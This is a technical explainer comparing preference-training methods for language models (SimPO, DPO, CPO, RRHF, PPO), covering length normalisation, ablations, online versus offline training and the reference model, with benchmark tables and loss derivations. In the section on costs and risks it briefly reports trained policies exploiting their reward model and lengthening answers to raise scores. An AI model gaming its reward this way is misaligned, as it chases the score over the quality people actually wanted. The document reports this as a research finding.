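### Average log-probability as a guide to generation

Meng and colleagues give two main reasons for using the average log-probability. One is that training should rank responses by the quantity that guides generation. DPO's reward can be high for an unlikely response. If the preferred response in the worked pair had log-probabilities of −25 under the policy and −27 under the reference model, the log-ratio would still be 2 and the DPO loss would still be 0.554. But the response's average log-probability under the policy would be −1.25, below the rejected response's −1.2.

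DPO's reward can rank a pair of responses correctly even when the trained model gives the preferred response a lower average log-probability. Meng and colleagues found this mismatch in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly after training. SimPO cannot produce this mismatch because its reward is the average log-probability multiplied by a constant.

But the average guides generation only in some cases. Beam search develops several candidate responses in parallel and often uses the average to choose among them. Multiple-choice tests often use it to select the model's answer. Chat models usually sample one token at a time, without comparing the averages of whole responses. Meng and colleagues did the same for one of their two main benchmarks. For the other, they took the most likely token at each step, which doesn't compare those averages either.

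When a model samples from its unmodified probabilities, the chance of a particular response depends on the sum of its token log-probabilities. In the worked pair, the preferred response has the higher average, but the policy is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to write exactly the rejected response. This doesn't mean the policy mostly writes short answers, because there are vastly more possible long responses than short ones. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes SimPO's reward ranking as matching the ranking by likelihood at generation time, which is true only if likelihood means the average log-probability per token.

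The argument is therefore better treated as a hypothesis, as Meng and colleagues present it. Their results on new preference pairs are more informative than the mismatch. SimPO's reward agreed with the labels on these pairs more often than DPO's, so the average seems to generalise well as a reward, whatever its exact relation to generation.

### How summed log-probabilities lead to long answers

The other reason is length. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, removing length normalisation made answers longer and more repetitive. One might expect shorter answers instead, because the sum gives longer responses a lower reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes length normalisation as a way to stop the model from preferring short responses.

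In the worked pair, training would have to raise the preferred response's average per token from −1.1 to −0.6 to bring its sum from −22 up to the rejected response's −12. The typical probability of a token would rise from 0.33 to 0.55 just to cancel the difference in length. Pairs with a longer preferred response thus train the policy to give the tokens of long responses unusually high probabilities.

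Pairs with a shorter preferred response do little to correct this. If the labels in the worked pair were swapped, the margin of CPO's preference term would be 1.0 instead of −1.0. The push would fall from 0.073 to 0.027, as if the pair were largely learned, even though the rejected response still had the higher average. Meng and colleagues found this pattern in a model trained without length normalisation, where the preferred response had the lower average when it was the shorter of the two. With length normalisation, it had the higher average whatever the difference in length.

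They also measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability on held-out data. A correlation of 0 would mean no consistent relation, and 1 would mean that longer responses always had the higher average.

| Training | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
| SimPO | 0.34 |
| DPO | 0.59 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 0.82 |

SimPO's correlation was similar to the SFT model's before preference training, so SimPO added little dependence on length. DPO falls in between because a long response also has a low sum under the reference model, and subtracting that sum removes part of the length effect. Part of the effect remains because the log-ratio is still a sum over tokens. If the policy raises every token's log-probability by 0.1 above the reference model's, a 20-token response gets a log-ratio of 2 and a 10-token response gets 1. *SteadyThought* (2026)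 gives this accumulation as the reason DPO is sensitive to differences in length.

These correlations don't predict how long the models' answers will be. DPO had the higher correlation, but SimPO's answers were up to 26% longer than DPO's on one benchmark and about 5% longer on another, although SimPO's were shorter with Llama-3-Instruct. Length normalisation had a clearer effect, shortening SimPO's answers by up to 25% in most cases.

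RRHF used length normalisation in April 2023, about a year before ORPO, another method without a reference model. *AlphaPO* (2025) nevertheless credits ORPO with introducing the idea, and names the Tulu models as an example of later work that adopted it from SimPO.

### What happens without length normalisation

An ablation removes one part of a method and retrains the model to measure how much that part contributes. Meng and colleagues ablated each of SimPO's two main parts and tested the resulting models on two sets of prompts. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against its own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 mostly technical problems and compares the answers with those of an older GPT-4, without correcting for length.

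| Model | Mistral-Base, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Mistral-Base, Arena-Hard | Mistral-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Mistral-Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 1.3% | 17.1% | 12.6% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 9.4% | 19.1% | 16.3% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 11.7% | 30.9% | 20.5% |

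Without length normalisation, SimPO loses most of its gain on AlpacaEval 2. For Mistral-Base, the gain falls from 13.1 to 3.5 points, and for Mistral-Instruct from 15.0 to 2.0. The loss is smaller on Arena-Hard, perhaps because that benchmark does not penalise long answers.

*AMoPO* (2025), which trains on several preference criteria at once and also uses no reference model, shows the same contrast. Removing length normalisation lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate from 58.5% to 40.5% on AlpacaEval 2, but only from 64.4% to 62.0% on Arena-Hard. A 14-billion-parameter model's win rate fell from 63.9% to 50.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 73.4% to 72.0% on Arena-Hard. The benefit of length normalisation therefore depends partly on the benchmark. *SimPER* (2025) tested a related method on benchmarks with fixed correct answers, where removing length normalisation lowered most scores but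 slightly raised one.

DPO also benefits from length normalisation. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025) added individual parts of newer methods to DPO and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each version. Dividing DPO's log-ratios by the number of tokens shortened the answers by about 10% and raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 1.8 points, averaged over two judges and over scoring with and without length control. They then combined length normalisation with two other changes to DPO. Removing length normalisation hurt this combined method more than removing either of the other changes, and lowered its length-controlled win rate from 51.7% to 45.7%.

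DPO's gain is much smaller than the 9.6 and 13.0 points that SimPO loses on the same benchmark without length normalisation. This is plausible because DPO's reference model already corrects for part of the length effect, a correction that methods using only the policy's probabilities lack.

Some losses don't need length normalisation, however. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) introduces a method that uses summed log-probabilities and rescales them within each batch of examples. Using averages instead raised accuracy on a set of standard benchmarks but did not significantly improve the AlpacaEval 2 win rate. The rescaling may already provide some of the benefit of length normalisation.

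### What the target margin contributes

The target margin γ matters less than length normalisation. On AlpacaEval 2, setting γ to 0 lowered the length-controlled win rate by 4.7 points for Mistral-Base and 1.2 points for Mistral-Instruct. The smaller drop for Mistral-Instruct is not surprising, because its best γ was only 0.3. Even without a margin, SimPO had a higher win rate than DPO on this measure in both settings.

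As Meng and colleagues raised γ, SimPO's reward agreed with more of the held-out labels, but the win rate rose at first and then fell. A larger γ also lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses. SimPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token, so, like DPO's loss, it can fall while both responses become less likely. With a large γ, training may keep widening the difference in this way after the preferred response has the higher reward.

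Zhao and colleagues found no benefit from adding a margin to DPO. The average win rate fell by 0.7 points without length normalisation and by 0.5 points with it. These drops are no larger than the uncertainty of a single win rate, which they estimate at 0.7 to 1.5 points for the GPT-4 judge. But performance declined steadily as they raised the margin, so a benefit is unlikely in their setup.

They explain the difference between DPO and SimPO by treating γ as a substitute for the reference model. Length-normalised DPO takes the preferred response's lead under the policy and subtracts its lead under the reference model, while SimPO subtracts γ. In the worked pair, the reference averages are −1.2 for the preferred response and −1.1 for the other, so with β = 2 the reference lead is 2 × (−1.2 + 1.1) = −0.2. The policy's lead is 0.2, so DPO's margin is 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4. With γ = 1, SimPO's margin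 is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

On this view, γ is the fixed amount by which an imaginary reference model favours every preferred response. DPO already subtracts a separate number for each pair, so it may gain little from subtracting a constant as well. The algebra is exact, but the explanation remains a hypothesis because Zhao and colleagues did not test why the margin helps SimPO.

### Which part of CPO earns its gain

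RRHF loses most of its improvement without its ranking loss. Xu and colleagues found that removing either term from CPO's loss made its translations worse.

However, CPO both drops DPO's reference model and adds a supervised term. An appendix to the CPO paper reports results for ordinary DPO with the supervised term added, which helps separate the effects of the two changes. The table combines these results with those for the starting model and for SFT on the preferred translations, which is the same as training with CPO's supervised term alone.

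| Training | From English, KIWI-XXL | From English, XCOMET | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| Supervised term alone | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| DPO with supervised term | 84.74 | 93.53 | 82.42 | 89.05 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

For translation out of English, the supervised term and DPO each lower the scores slightly when used alone, but together they raise KIWI-XXL by 2.08 points. Dropping the reference model adds another point on KIWI-XXL and half a point on XCOMET. Both of these gains are below the 1.24 points that Xu and colleagues require for a meaningful difference.

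For translation into English, removing the reference model makes almost no difference. The supervised term alone provides 1.66 of CPO's 2.37-point gain on XCOMET and about half of its much smaller gain on KIWI-XXL.

Most of CPO's advantage over DPO in these experiments therefore comes from the supervised term, which users can add to DPO without changing anything else. CPO still needs less memory and computation. Xu and colleagues used DPO's default β of 0.1 and do not report trying other values, so a better-tuned DPO might have needed the supervised term less.

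The supervised term counteracts likelihood displacement. This could explain why it helps so much here, because two good translations of one sentence are often very similar. Xu and colleagues do not measure displacement, but they also attribute DPO's poor results to the lack of a term that steers the model towards the preferred translations.

### The supervised term outside translation

In chat, Zhao and colleagues found that adding a supervised term to length-normalised DPO lowered the average of their four win rates by 2.3 points, and the length-controlled win rate with GPT-4 as the judge fell from 44.3% to 39.9%. The training data may explain why this result differs from the one in translation. Their preferred responses were the best of five samples from the model itself, so it could learn little new by imitating them. Xu and colleagues' preferred translations came from GPT-4 and human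 translators as well as the model itself, and were often better than what the model would have written.

The supervised term may be more useful for tasks that require exact reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends adding one to DPO for mathematics, code and logic, to keep the policy from collapsing. Meng and colleagues tested their chat-trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama-3-Instruct solved 68.7% before preference training, 67.4% after CPO and 66.1% after RRHF, but only 49.8% after DPO and 50.7% after SimPO.

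The supervised term doesn't always protect mathematical ability. With Mistral-Base, RRHF reduced the GSM8K score from 28.1% to 4.8%, while CPO raised it to 33.1%. These methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison only suggests that the supervised term caused the better results.

CPO's use of summed log-probabilities probably also matters less in translation than in chat. Translations of the same sentence usually have similar lengths, so the sum and the average tend to rank them the same way. Answers to an open question can differ greatly in length, and the chat models that Meng and colleagues trained with CPO wrote answers about 50% longer on average than those of the SimPO models.

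Developers can also combine the two methods. CPO-SimPO uses SimPO's length-normalised preference loss with its target margin and adds CPO's supervised term:

L = L_SimPO − λ log π_θ(y_w | x)

*Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* describes this combination as better performing and more stable, so it adds SimPO to its own variant of CPO. The chat results suggest tuning λ and including zero among the values tried.

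## Online and offline training

PPO trains on responses the policy has just generated, while DPO, CPO, SimPO and RRHF normally train on stored responses. An experiment that compares PPO with one of the other four therefore often varies both the objective and the data.

### When a response appears and who wrote it

Online training uses responses generated during training, while offline training uses responses generated beforehand. A response is on-policy if the current policy generated it, and off-policy if it came from any other source, including an earlier version of the same policy. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines both pairs of terms, but it also requires online responses to come from the current policy, so the two distinctions largely coincide under its definitions.

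Stored responses may differ from the policy's own at the start of training, because another model or a person wrote them. A further gap opens during training, because the policy changes and the stored responses don't. Guo and colleagues checked the initial gap with GPT-2 Large, an older language model, which gave clearly lower log-probabilities to texts from the newer PaLM 2-S than to its own. Rafailov and colleagues advise fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO, which narrows the initial gap but not the later one.

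The table applies both distinctions to some common setups.

| Setup | Do responses appear during training? | Did the current policy write them? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a public dataset | No | No |
| SimPO's Instruct setting | No | Only at the first update |
| RRHF repeated in rounds | Between rounds | Four of the six, at the first update of each round |
| PPO, several updates on one batch | Yes | At the first update; after that, a slightly older policy did |
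| DPO on pairs sampled and judged at every step | Yes | Yes |

In SimPO's Instruct setting, the starting model generated the responses, so there is no gap between the data and the model until training changes the model. Researchers often loosely call such data on-policy, but under the strict definition the data are off-policy from the second update onward.

In the repeated version of RRHF, Yuan and colleagues sampled new responses only after three passes over the data, or about 3,600 updates. Repeating these offline rounds amounts to a slow form of online training. Every round kept the two responses from the original dataset, so a third of the data was always off-policy.

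PPO is online but not strictly on-policy, because only the first update on a batch uses responses from the current policy. Users often make only a few updates before generating a new batch (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*).

PPO also has an offline part. Its reward model normally learns from stored comparisons, then scores responses from a policy that has since changed, so these responses differ from the ones in the comparisons. Guo and colleagues point out that offline DPO has the same mismatch, but in PPO it affects the reward model instead of the policy.

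These cases form a scale, which Lanchantin and colleagues describe with s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Training is fully online when s = 1 and offline when that model is never refreshed. They call everything in between semi-online.

### Which methods can run online

DPO, CPO, SimPO and RRHF can all run in either mode, because their losses don't depend on who wrote the responses or when. Online DPO, for example, repeats the following steps:

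1. Draw a prompt and sample two responses from the current policy.
2. Ask a judge which response is better.
3. Make an ordinary DPO update on this pair.

Guo and colleagues used a language model, PaLM 2-L, as the judge in their experiments. They ran it on each pair of responses twice, once in each order, and averaged the results because the order influences such judges.

The policy's parameters now affect both the probabilities in the loss formula and which responses the policy writes. Guo and colleagues ignore the second effect when they compute the gradient and treat the sampled pair as fixed data, so each update is the same one offline DPO would make on that pair. Iterated DPO applies the same idea in rounds, each with a large set of new pairs.

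The procedure works with any differentiable loss on preference pairs, including those of CPO and SimPO. The NVIDIA researchers have run SimPO's loss on online data, and Yuan and colleagues have run RRHF online. Training CPO online may make its supervised term less useful. Lanchantin and colleagues added such a term to online and semi-online DPO for mathematics and saw no benefit. They explain that the preferred responses lost little probability even without the term, so it had little to correct.

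PPO is harder to move from online to offline training. The probability ratio in its objective requires the response's probability under the model that generated it, which doesn't exist if a person wrote the response. Even if another model wrote it and the probabilities are available, the ratio may start far outside the clipping range. If the policy is three times as likely as the original model to write a response with a positive advantage, the ratio is 3, above the usual limit of 1.2, and the response contributes nothing to the update. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, studied a pairwise loss instead of PPO partly because they saw no clear way to optimise PPO's loss offline.

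So PPO's need for recent responses belongs to its objective, while offline training is only customary for the other four.

To train online, DPO, SimPO, CPO and RRHF need a source of labels for newly generated responses. In most projects, people are too slow to provide them. Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 updates, or 256,000 samples, before the policy's behaviour visibly changed. A reward model or a judge model can label that many, but it takes up memory and makes errors. PPO already includes a reward model and generates responses during training, so it needs nothing extra.

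### Responses that the stored data leave out

The main theoretical argument against offline training is that the data do not determine the probability of responses that never appear in them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed this with an example of three responses, in which comparing y₁ with y₂ does not determine the probability of y₃. Xu, Fu and colleagues constructed a more extreme version, in which the reference model never generates y₃ and the only label prefers y₁ to y₂.

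| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Policy from PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, the DPO loss is

L = log(1 + (b/a)^β)

The loss is zero whenever b = 0 and a > 0, however small a is. All the remaining probability can go to y₃, which isn't in the formula. PPO can't learn such a policy because its KL penalty is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference model. Xu, Fu and colleagues also prove a general result: every policy that PPO can reach by maximising its objective with a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but PPO can't reach some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss.

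The zero in the example makes PPO look safer than it is, since a real language model gives almost every text a nonzero probability. Suppose the reference model gives y₃ a probability of one in a million and β is 0.1. By the formula for the optimal policy, PPO would then make y₃ more likely than y₁ if the reward model scored y₃ more than 0.1 × log(500,000) ≈ 1.3 points higher. The penalty discourages large moves toward unusual responses, but a large enough error in the reward model can outweigh it.

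The example also shows only what the DPO loss permits. Training starts from the reference model, so something has to push probability toward y₃, and likelihood displacement can do this. In Xu, Fu and colleagues' toy experiment, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO gave such responses low probabilities despite errors in its reward model.

Better data might solve the problem. If the dataset also contained a comparison in which y₁ beats y₃, the loss would lower the probability of y₃. Online training can produce that comparison by itself. Once y₃ has a probability of 0.2, a pair of fresh samples includes it at least once 36% of the time, and a competent judge will mark it down. Xu, Fu and colleagues largely agree, since they identify the narrow coverage of preference data as the root of the problem.

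A safety experiment by Xu, Fu and colleagues gives this claim some support. A model trained with DPO on stored pairs answered safely 71.8% of the time. They then generated new responses, labelled them with a learned reward model and trained on them, which raised the rate to 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. However, the new labels came from a different source and the reference model changed in every round, so the new responses may not explain the whole gain. Keeping only the stored pairs with one safe and one unsafe response raised the rate to 95.8% without any new responses. Both the filtering and the repeated training also made the answers less helpful.

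Sampling new responses doesn't make up for topics missing from the prompts either, because a policy gets no correction on algebra from answering questions about travel or cooking. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model online on chat prompts alone, its accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both chat and mathematics prompts raised it to 57.3%.

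### Coverage is only part of the explanation

Tang and colleagues tested the coverage explanation directly by using the IPO loss throughout and changing only where the responses came from. They first relabelled four public datasets with a "gold" preference model of 11 billion parameters. They trained the offline policy, which had 770 million parameters, directly on those labels. For the online policy, they trained another preference model on the same labels and used it to label new pairs of responses, so online training had no extra information about the gold model's preferences.

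The online policies still generally won more comparisons at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The advantage was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for harmlessness and general chat. Tang and colleagues tried many combinations of settings for offline training but only one for online training, so poor tuning of the offline runs probably doesn't explain the difference.

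They then saved every pair that the online policy had generated, together with its label, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. This dataset had the same coverage as the online run, but the new policy did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the chat dataset, where it came much closer to the online policy. This suggests that coverage isn't the whole explanation for the gap between online and offline training.

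The order of the data seems to matter because a response is most useful while the policy is still likely to write it. In the online run, the policy trained on each pair just after producing it. After shuffling, it might train on a pair from the end of the run at its first update and one from the beginning at its last. Mild shuffling did no harm, and performance fell only when Tang and colleagues mixed the data more thoroughly. This fits the common practice of making several PPO updates on one batch.

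Offline training did not match online training even when the responses were of high quality. Tang and colleagues generated a dataset with the finished online policy, which was far better than the starting model, and trained a new policy on it offline. The new policy was only slightly better than the starting model. Pairs in which one response came from the starting model worked better than pairs from two later versions of the online policy. For offline training, the responses' similarity to the policy's own therefore seems to matter more than their quality. This supports the sampling in SimPO's Instruct setting, although Tang and colleagues did not test SimPO.

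Their results also show that a policy can become better at ranking responses without becoming much better at writing them. Used as classifiers, the offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly. The online policies were right less than half the time, but wrote better responses. The likelihood of the stored preferred responses fell in all the runs, most steeply in the offline ones.

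Two further results are more compatible with the coverage explanation. With larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, training on the shuffled data came closer to online training on two of three tasks, though the gap for ordinary offline data closed more slowly. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain imitation of the preferred response, training on the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. CPO and RRHF also contain an imitation term, so they might depend less on the order of the data, but no experiment here tests that.

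### Fresh responses and better labels

Guo and colleagues used human raters to measure the advantage of online training. They trained PaLM 2-XS, a small language model, with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method with a hinge loss. The offline versions used stored responses with human labels, and the online versions used fresh responses with labels from PaLM 2-L. The table shows how often raters preferred each version.

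| Task | Loss | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Summaries | IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Summaries | SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |
| Helpfulness | DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

On summaries, offline DPO's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 updates, while online DPO's continued to rise. The online model wrote longer responses, but raters still scored it higher when Guo and colleagues compared responses of similar length.

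These results overstate the effect of training on fresh responses, because the labels changed too. When Guo and colleagues used smaller models as the judge on the summarization task, most of the advantage of online training disappeared.

| Judge for online DPO | Online DPO's win rate against offline DPO |
|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS, the same size as the policy | 35.8% |
| PaLM 2-S | 46.7% |
| PaLM 2-L | 82.1% |

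Gemini Pro, another language model, picked the winner in these comparisons. With either of the smaller judges, online DPO lost to offline DPO, so fresh responses did not make up for worse labels. But a weak judge is not always a problem. On the helpfulness task, a PaLM 2-S policy with the smaller PaLM 2-XS as its judge beat offline DPO 59.4% of the time. With PaLM 2-L as the judge, it won 89.3% of the time.

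A developer with good human labels but only a weak judge may therefore get better results from offline training. The policy can also gain some of a strong judge's ability, which is useful in practice but makes the experiment a poor measure of the effect of online sampling alone.

### How often to refresh the responses

Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often they sampled new responses from the policy while keeping the source of the labels the same. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and on chat, where a reward model scored several responses and the best and worst formed the pair. Even the offline runs used responses sampled from the starting model, so the training responses and the policy's own responses had the same distribution at the start.

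| Responses refreshed | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Every update (online) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

The mathematics columns show accuracy in per cent. The chat columns come from separate runs judged by GPT-4o, with length control on AlpacaEval 2.

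For mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates gave the full benefit. The three refreshed versions differed by about the statistical error on Math500, and by less on NuminaMath.

Chat tasks needed new responses more often. With new responses every 10 updates, the policy gained 21.7 of the 23.4 points that separate offline from online training on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard it gained only 4.8 of 12.2 points, but with new responses every 5 updates it gained 11.6. The Arena-Hard result for 10 updates may partly reflect the choice of judge, because an older version of GPT-4 gave that model 59.4, close to the online model's 60.1.

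Refreshing the responses every 100 updates made chat training unstable. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, and 32 updates covered them all, so the policy would have trained on the same responses about three times before receiving new ones. The right interval probably depends on how much the policy changes between refreshes, which depends on the learning rate and the number of prompts.

The experiment is not perfectly controlled either, because in some runs the reference model changed whenever the generating model did, and it used only one starting model. But the offline runs did much worse than the online runs on both kinds of task, and the offline and online data differed far less than in Guo and colleagues' comparison.

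Using more of the fresh responses did not help. When Lanchantin and colleagues paired every correct mathematics answer with every incorrect one and averaged the losses, the results were much the same as with one random pair. This agrees with the NVIDIA comparison of two and four stored responses.

Yuan and colleagues' rounds of RRHF are much further apart, with about 3,600 updates between refreshes. The average reward rose from −1.02 to −0.96 in the second round, which is probably a real gain. It rose to −0.94 in the third, but that increase is within the variation between repeated runs. Human raters also preferred the second-round model to the first-round model in 10% of comparisons and called the rest ties.

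### The cost in time and computation

Yuan and colleagues took 4 to 6 hours to sample responses for RRHF and another 4 to 6 hours to train on them offline with eight A100 graphics processors. The online version took about 30 hours, about three times as long as sampling and offline training combined. At these rates, three rounds of sampling and offline training would take 24 to 36 hours, roughly as long as the online run.

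Generation is slow because a model produces a response one token at a time, whereas training can process all the tokens of a finished response at once. An online run on one set of processors has to keep switching between generation and training. Lanchantin and colleagues used separate processors instead, 32 for training and 8 for generation in most runs. Some of the generated text also goes unused. In their mathematics runs, about half of the prompts in each batch produced no preference pair because the sampled answers were all correct or all wrong.

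Stored responses can also be reused. A developer can train five DPO models with different values of β on the same dataset, but each online run has to generate and score its own responses.

Online training also has risks that extra computation doesn't remove. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs, responses grew longer over time because the reward model gave longer responses higher rewards, so they chose the final model using a length-corrected reward. In Yuan and colleagues' online run, the policy exploited the reward model more severely, and they had to add a KL penalty. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, the policy's choice of next token became much less varied, and attempts to prevent this had mixed results.

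Semi-online training saves time. The model that generates responses doesn't change between refreshes, so it can write the responses for all the updates in that interval in parallel while training continues on other processors. Longer intervals can save more time. Lanchantin and colleagues expect the saving to matter most for large models, whose responses take the most computation to generate.

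## What the reference model does, and what happens without it

PPO and DPO both use a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference model. PPO uses it to penalize drift, lowering the reward for text that the starting model would rarely write. DPO uses it to compute an offset, which is one fixed number for each preference pair. RRHF, CPO and SimPO have no reference model, and the argument for omitting it differs for each method.

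### A penalty on drift and an offset for each pair

PPO computes its penalty on responses the policy has just generated, so if the policy starts producing unusual text, the reward for that text falls.

DPO runs the reference model only on the two stored responses in each pair. Regrouping the terms inside σ shows what this contributes:

DPO margin = β[log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x)] − β[log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)]

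The part before the middle minus sign is CPO's margin, and the part after it is the offset. The pair in the worked example has reference log-probabilities of −24 and −11, so with β = 0.1 the offset is 0.1 × (−24 + 11) = −1.3. CPO's margin for this pair is −1.0, and subtracting the offset gives DPO's margin, −1.0 − (−1.3) = 0.3.

The offset doesn't depend on θ, so it changes the weight of an update but not its direction. In the worked example, the weight is σ(−0.3) = 0.43 with the reference model and σ(1.0) = 0.73 without it.

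Every pair starts DPO training with a weight of 0.5. The weight falls as the policy moves in the labelled direction on that pair, whichever response the policy favoured at the start. This decrease is the only effect of the KL penalty left in DPO's updates, and it applies only to the stored responses. If the policy drifts towards other text, the offset stays the same.

SimPO subtracts a constant γ where DPO subtracts the offset. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* gives this substitution some support, because in its DPO run on Pythia 1B, a small open model, the batch average of the difference between the two reference log-probabilities stayed within a fairly narrow range during training. But a batch average can hide large differences between pairs, and a positive constant can't match a negative offset such as −1.3.

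### RRHF: no fresh responses to penalise

RRHF, unlike PPO, samples its responses before training, so Yuan and colleagues conclude that it doesn't need the KL term. Offline RRHF does not produce new responses on which to compute a penalty, but training still changes the policy, and the loss doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

Their perplexity figures give an indirect measure. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, so a text whose tokens each have probability 0.05 has a perplexity of 20. Ordinary, fluent text has a low perplexity. The probabilities come from GPT-2 Medium, an older model that played no part in the training. Alpaca-sft is a version of Alpaca that Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned on the dataset's preferred responses.

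| Starting model | Before preference training | After RRHF | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 14.34 | 14.75 | 13.84 |
| Alpaca-sft | 18.98 | 18.10 | 19.10 |
| LLaMA | 20.78 | 67.12 | 42.53 |

RRHF hardly changed the perplexity of the two Alpaca models. LLaMA's perplexity more than tripled under RRHF, but it also doubled under PPO, which used a reference model. Yuan and colleagues suggest that LLaMA suffered because it had no instruction training. That can't be the whole reason, because RRHF brought LLaMA's perplexity down to 17.03 when they generated the training samples with a less varied search. In offline training, the choice of stored responses seems to affect drift more than the absence of a penalty does.

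### CPO: a uniform reference and an upper bound

CPO's preference term is DPO's loss with a uniform reference model U, which gives every response the same probability and so makes every offset zero. Nobody would choose U as a description of good text, so Xu and colleagues justify it with a theorem. It considers DPO with a different reference, an ideal policy π_w that always writes the preferred response, and states that

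L(π_θ; π_w) + C ≤ L(π_θ; U)

where L(π_θ; π_w) is the DPO loss with π_w as the reference, L(π_θ; U) is CPO's preference term, and C is a constant. Lowering CPO's loss would then also lower a ceiling on the other loss.

The proof is short. For one pair, let a and b be the policy's probabilities for the preferred and the rejected response, and let q be the ideal policy's probability for the rejected one. The ideal policy gives the preferred response a probability of 1, whose logarithm is zero, so

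L(π_θ; π_w) = −log σ(β log a − β log b + β log q) = log(1 + (b/a)^β / q^β)

Adding β log q to both sides gives

L(π_θ; π_w) + β log q = log(q^β + (b/a)^β)

Since q is at most 1, the right-hand side is at most log(1 + (b/a)^β), which is CPO's preference term. The constant C is the average of β log q over the dataset, which matches the expression derived in the appendix to the CPO paper.

The proof assumes that the ideal policy gives the preferred response a probability of 1. The rejected response then has a probability of 0, so q is 0. This makes C minus infinity and the DPO loss plus infinity, so their sum is undefined. The proof requires only that q lie between 0 and 1 and doesn't address this problem.

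One way around the problem is to let q approach zero without reaching it. The left-hand side then approaches −m, where m = β log(a/b) is CPO's margin, and the theorem becomes −m ≤ log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). This inequality is true for every number m, so in the limit the theorem holds for any policy and any labels.

The upper bound is CPO's loss minus C. The table uses β = 0.1 and log q = −50, so C is −5. How loose the bound is depends on the policy, so a very negative C does not necessarily make it loose.

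| CPO's margin m | CPO's preference loss | DPO loss with the ideal reference | Ceiling on that loss | Weight in CPO | Weight with the ideal reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | 6.00 | 6.31 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 5.01 | 5.69 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2.13 | 5.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 |

While the policy ranks the pair wrongly, CPO's loss is only 0.31 above the DPO loss with the ideal reference, which it approximates. Once the policy ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, the gap grows to 2.92. The training weights also diverge. At a margin of 3, CPO gives the pair almost no weight, while DPO with the ideal reference would still give it nearly full weight. CPO's loss is therefore a poor approximation for pairs the policy has already learned.

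The same steps prove the theorem without the impossible assumption, as long as the reference model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. C is then minus the average offset. When the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability, as in the worked pair, the inequality reverses. The pair's DPO loss plus C is 0.55 + 1.3 = 1.85, which is more than CPO's preference loss of 1.31. The bound therefore doesn't support dropping an ordinary SFT reference model on pairs like this one.

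CPO has better experimental support. When Xu and colleagues gave DPO the same supervised term, it still did no better than CPO, so the reference model gave no measurable benefit in translation. But they trained only about 12 million parameters, or 0.1% of the model, which limits how freely the policy can change. Training all the parameters on another task might require a stronger constraint on the policy.

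### SimPO: drift that stayed small

Meng and colleagues attribute the small drift in their SimPO experiments to a low learning rate, preference data that cover many subjects and tasks, and language models' general ability to learn new data without forgetting what they knew. They don't claim that SimPO's objective limits drift.

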